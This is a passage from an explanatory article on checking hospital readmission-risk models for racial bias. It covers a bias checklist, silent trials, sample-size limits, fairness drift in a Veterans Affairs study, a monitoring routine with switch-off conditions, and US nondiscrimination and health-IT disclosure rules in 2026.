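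The last row is easy to neglect because the problem lies in how people use the model. The checklist's developers cite an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants, some of which included a risk estimate. Adding the estimate lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% but raised it for poorer defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%. Hospital staff also use their own judgement. With one readmission model, enrolment in the prevention programme matched the score for only 65% of patients.

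The checklist's developers tried it on four logistic regression models, imagining a hospital that wanted to reduce readmissions. They found the most areas of possible bias in LACE and the HOSPITAL score. They had the fewest concerns about HATRIX, which had been tested repeatedly by its own developers over two and a half years. They had the most unanswered questions about the readmission model in Johns Hopkins ACG, a widely used commercial system.

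One concern about LACE and HOSPITAL is that they use only four and seven predictors, respectively. The developers cite a study in which racial differences in readmission after a heart attack disappeared once researchers adjusted for a comprehensive set of patient factors. Models with so few predictors can't capture most of those factors.

ACG's makers built it on insurance claims, but many hospitals run it on electronic records. The records include prescriptions that patients never collected, which claims leave out. Black patients fill fewer of their prescriptions on average, so using records instead of claims could distort their scores more than white patients'.

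These ratings show what a hospital should investigate, but they don't measure how biased a model is. They also depend on what each model's developers chose to publish. The checklist's developers worried that all four models could underestimate risk for people who have trouble getting care. When some of the same researchers later measured error rates in Maryland and Florida, LACE and HOSPITAL missed a larger share of white patients. This result doesn't rule out their concern, but a hospital can't tell from a checklist which group a model will miss more often.

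### Testing on local patients

In a silent trial, the model scores current patients and the hospital stores the scores without showing them to staff. Unlike a run on old records, this tests the live data feed. For each patient, the hospital can compare the live score with one calculated later from the finished record. If live scores are lower, some of the information the model needs is arriving too late. The hospital should make this comparison for each racial group. If records from other hospitals take a week to arrive, for example, live scores will be too low mainly for patients who use several hospitals.

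A silent trial is usually too short to measure a racial gap. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 discharges a year, a fifth of them Black patients and the rest white, and 15% of each group are readmitted within 30 days. A three-month trial includes only about 75 readmissions of Black patients, so the margin of error on the gap in false negative rates is about plus or minus 12 percentage points. Using two years of past discharges reduces this to about 4 points. The hospital therefore needs past data to measure the gap and the silent trial to check that the model works the same way on live data.

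The trial also provides a baseline that the hospital can't get later. Suppose the model flags 60 of every 100 patients who would return, for a false negative rate of 40%. Once staff act on the scores, their help might prevent a fifth of those 60 readmissions, so that 48 flagged patients and 40 unflagged ones return. The false negative rate then appears to be 45%, although the model hasn't changed. If the help reaches one racial group more often than another, it can create an apparent accuracy gap in the same way.

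Once the model is in use, the hospital should record which patients received help, so that its analysts can account for any readmissions the help prevented. Otherwise, updating the model on the new outcomes could lead it to rate the patients who most need help as low risk.

### An owner and conditions for switching off

One named person should be responsible for the model and have the authority to switch it off. The hospital should agree on the conditions in advance, before staff come to depend on the score. They might include:

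- The share of patients flagged changes by more than a fifth in a month, and nobody can explain why.
- Readmissions in any racial group differ from the predicted number by more than 20%, and the difference is too large to be chance.
- The vendor changes the model without giving the hospital time to test it.
- The hospital no longer has follow-up care to offer the patients it flags.

These limits are examples, and each hospital has to choose its own. A model's output can change suddenly. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) mentions a sepsis model that was temporarily turned off because its alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. The plan should also name a substitute, such as a simpler score or a nurse's judgement, so that patients still get help while the model is off.

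The owner should keep a record of the patients staff added, removed or failed to reach, with their recorded race. Nonalgorithmic's post describes Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the share to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. The public knows this only because Medicare kept records that a lawsuit later made public.

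### Fairness drift in the Veterans Affairs system

Davis and colleagues studied fairness drift, their term for changes in accuracy gaps after a model is finished. They used 1,739,666 surgical cases from 1,041,947 patients of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans. They trained models on cases from 2013, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with white patients and women with men.

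The models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees grown on random samples of the data. They predicted unplanned readmission, pneumonia and death within 30 days of surgery, using information from before the operation and excluding race. The readmission model had an AUC of 0.76. At a threshold of 8.8%, it flagged 69% of the patients who were readmitted, and 18% of the patients it flagged were readmitted. Its sensitivity was 2 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 14 points lower for women than for men, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

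The researchers left one copy of each model unchanged. For a second copy, a program monitored calibration over time. When calibration worsened, the program used recent cases to choose between keeping the model as it was, shifting all the scores, stretching them, or reshaping them more flexibly. These corrections used data from all patients together, and the program never retrained a model from scratch. It corrected the readmission model six times, the pneumonia model four times and the death model twice.

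The readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, and the unchanged readmission model deteriorated more than the other two. It deteriorated about equally for Black and white patients, so the gaps between the two groups stayed roughly the same. The table shows overall accuracy. Specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) followed the same pattern.

| Outcome | Groups compared | Accuracy gap in the unchanged model | Effect of updating on the gap |
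|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Black and white | Stable | None |
| Readmission | Women and men | Widened | Brought it back to about its 2013 size |
| Pneumonia | Black and white | Widened | Accuracy improved for both groups, but the gap remained |
| Pneumonia | Women and men | Widened | None |
| Death | Women and men | Widened | Slowed the widening |

The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both racial groups, but it fell more for Black patients. The paper is inconsistent about whether updating the model affected its gap between women and men. The statistical tests showed no effect, but according to the discussion section, updating reduced some of the gap.

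In the unchanged pneumonia model, however, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed, but only because the predictions for men got worse. Updating the model improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a larger gap than in the unchanged model. A hospital that tracked only the gap would have concluded that the model improved before the update and got worse after it.

Updating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy and calibration, but lowered its sensitivity (the share of readmitted patients it flagged) below the 2013 level. The fixed threshold probably explains this. As readmissions became rarer, the unchanged model's scores were increasingly too high, so it flagged more patients and caught more of those who returned. Recalibration lowered the scores, which had much the same effect as raising the threshold. The updates would have made little difference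 to a hospital that always calls its 20 highest-scoring patients.

The stable racial gap for readmission is encouraging, but it may not apply to a model that scores patients at discharge. About 60% of the operations were outpatient procedures, 91% of the patients were men, and the 30-day window started at surgery. Davis and colleagues could not analyse racial groups other than Black and white patients. Their test for steady trends over ten years could miss a gap that opened and then closed. The calibration gap between Black and white patients widened in 2023, the last year of data, for both readmission and pneumonia.

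### A monitoring routine

Even a national system can't measure racial gaps precisely every quarter. The VA data include roughly 620 readmissions of Black patients and 2,500 of white patients per quarter, which is enough to measure a gap in false negative rates only to within about 4 percentage points. A single hospital has to collect data for much longer. The next table uses the hospital described above, with 10,000 discharges a year, and assumes a false negative rate of 37% in both groups. The last two columns give the 95% margins of error.

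| Data checked | Readmissions, Black patients | Readmissions, white patients | Gap in false negative rate | Actual ÷ predicted readmissions, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, 3 months | 75 | 300 | 12 points | 21% |
| One hospital, 1 year | 300 | 1,200 | 6 points | 10% |
| One hospital, 2 years | 600 | 2,400 | 4 points | 7% |
| Five hospitals, 3 months | 375 | 1,500 | 5 points | 9% |
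| Five hospitals, 1 year | 1,500 | 6,000 | 3 points | 5% |

Drift in the gap is harder to detect than the gap itself, because both the old and the new measurement are uncertain. If the single hospital compares one year's gap with the next, the change is uncertain by almost 9 points either way. For five hospitals of the same size, it is uncertain by about 4 points.

A practical routine for the single hospital would be:

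- **Every month**, check missing data, average scores and the share of patients flagged in each racial group. This requires no outcomes, so it can reveal a broken data feed within weeks.
- **Every quarter**, check calibration and the false negative rate for all patients together. With 375 readmissions, the false negative rate is uncertain by about 5 points.
- **Every year**, repeat the full audit by race on the latest two years of discharges, and report each group's results as well as the gaps.
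- **Before every update**, run the old and new versions on the same patients, and count how many in each racial group cross the threshold in each direction. Comparing the same patients removes much of the chance variation.

The hospital has to wait at least 30 days after each period ends to know the outcomes. If it checks a single measure every quarter using 95% intervals, it should expect about one false alarm every five years, and more if it checks several measures. Davis and colleagues used a stricter standard of 1% to reduce false alarms. A hospital could apply the same standard to moderate changes but investigate a very large one immediately.

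A small hospital may never have enough readmissions in some racial groups to measure the model's accuracy for them. It can pool results with other hospitals that use the same model, as long as they all count readmissions the same way and also check each hospital's own results for obvious failures.

### Federal law in December 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to health programmes that receive federal money, which include almost every American hospital. One part of the regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, deals with decision tools. According to the government's online code, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), it imposes three duties on a hospital:

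- It must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
- It must make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify uses of tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The definition includes any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, so even a paper score can qualify. Adisa's readmission model uses race, so a hospital using it would have to identify it and reduce the risk of discrimination. The Medicare measure leaves out race but uses age, so the same duties would apply. LACE uses neither, so the duty to identify tools may not cover it, unless its list of illnesses counts as a measure of disability. The rule doesn't mention postcodes or other variables that can stand in for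 race. A vendor might therefore remove a model from the duty to identify tools by deleting the protected characteristics, even if its predictions barely changed, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated provisions of the rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, but it left these duties in place. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists the vacated provisions. Section 92.210 is not among them, and the notice confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. The online code still included the section in July 2026.

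The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule through the procedures of earlier civil rights laws. It can order a hospital to remedy the effects of discrimination. If a hospital fails to provide information, the office can try to reach a voluntary resolution, then find a violation and begin the process of suspending or ending federal funds. Few hospitals could survive losing Medicare payments, but the office may be reluctant to carry out this threat. The regulation doesn't define "reasonable efforts". A hospital's best evidence that it made them is probably a dated record of its checklist, its results by race and what it changed. States can give patients stronger protection than the federal rule does.

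Separate federal rules require vendors to disclose the 31 source attributes. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for record systems, applied the rules to any predictive tool a vendor supplied as part of a certified product, even if another company had developed it. The rules therefore cover many readmission scores.

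ONC removed the requirement in its HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, issued in October 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) also reports that the rule eliminates these disclosures, often called model cards. Nonalgorithmic adds that it ends vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. Until then, hospitals that haven't saved their vendors' disclosures can ask for them under the federal requirement.

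According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that responsibility for safe algorithms belongs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety. This objection is persuasive, because a committee choosing a model can't do its job without a description of the training data, even if a nurse with a patient waiting has little use for one.

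Two years earlier, ONC's own *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had also presented the disclosures as a way to help clinicians comply with the nondiscrimination rule, and encouraged them to tell vendors to "show me the source attributes!" From 28 December, hospitals will still have to find out which of their tools use race, but vendors will no longer have to give them this information unless a contract requires it. Many decision tools in record systems also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the main federal check on them.
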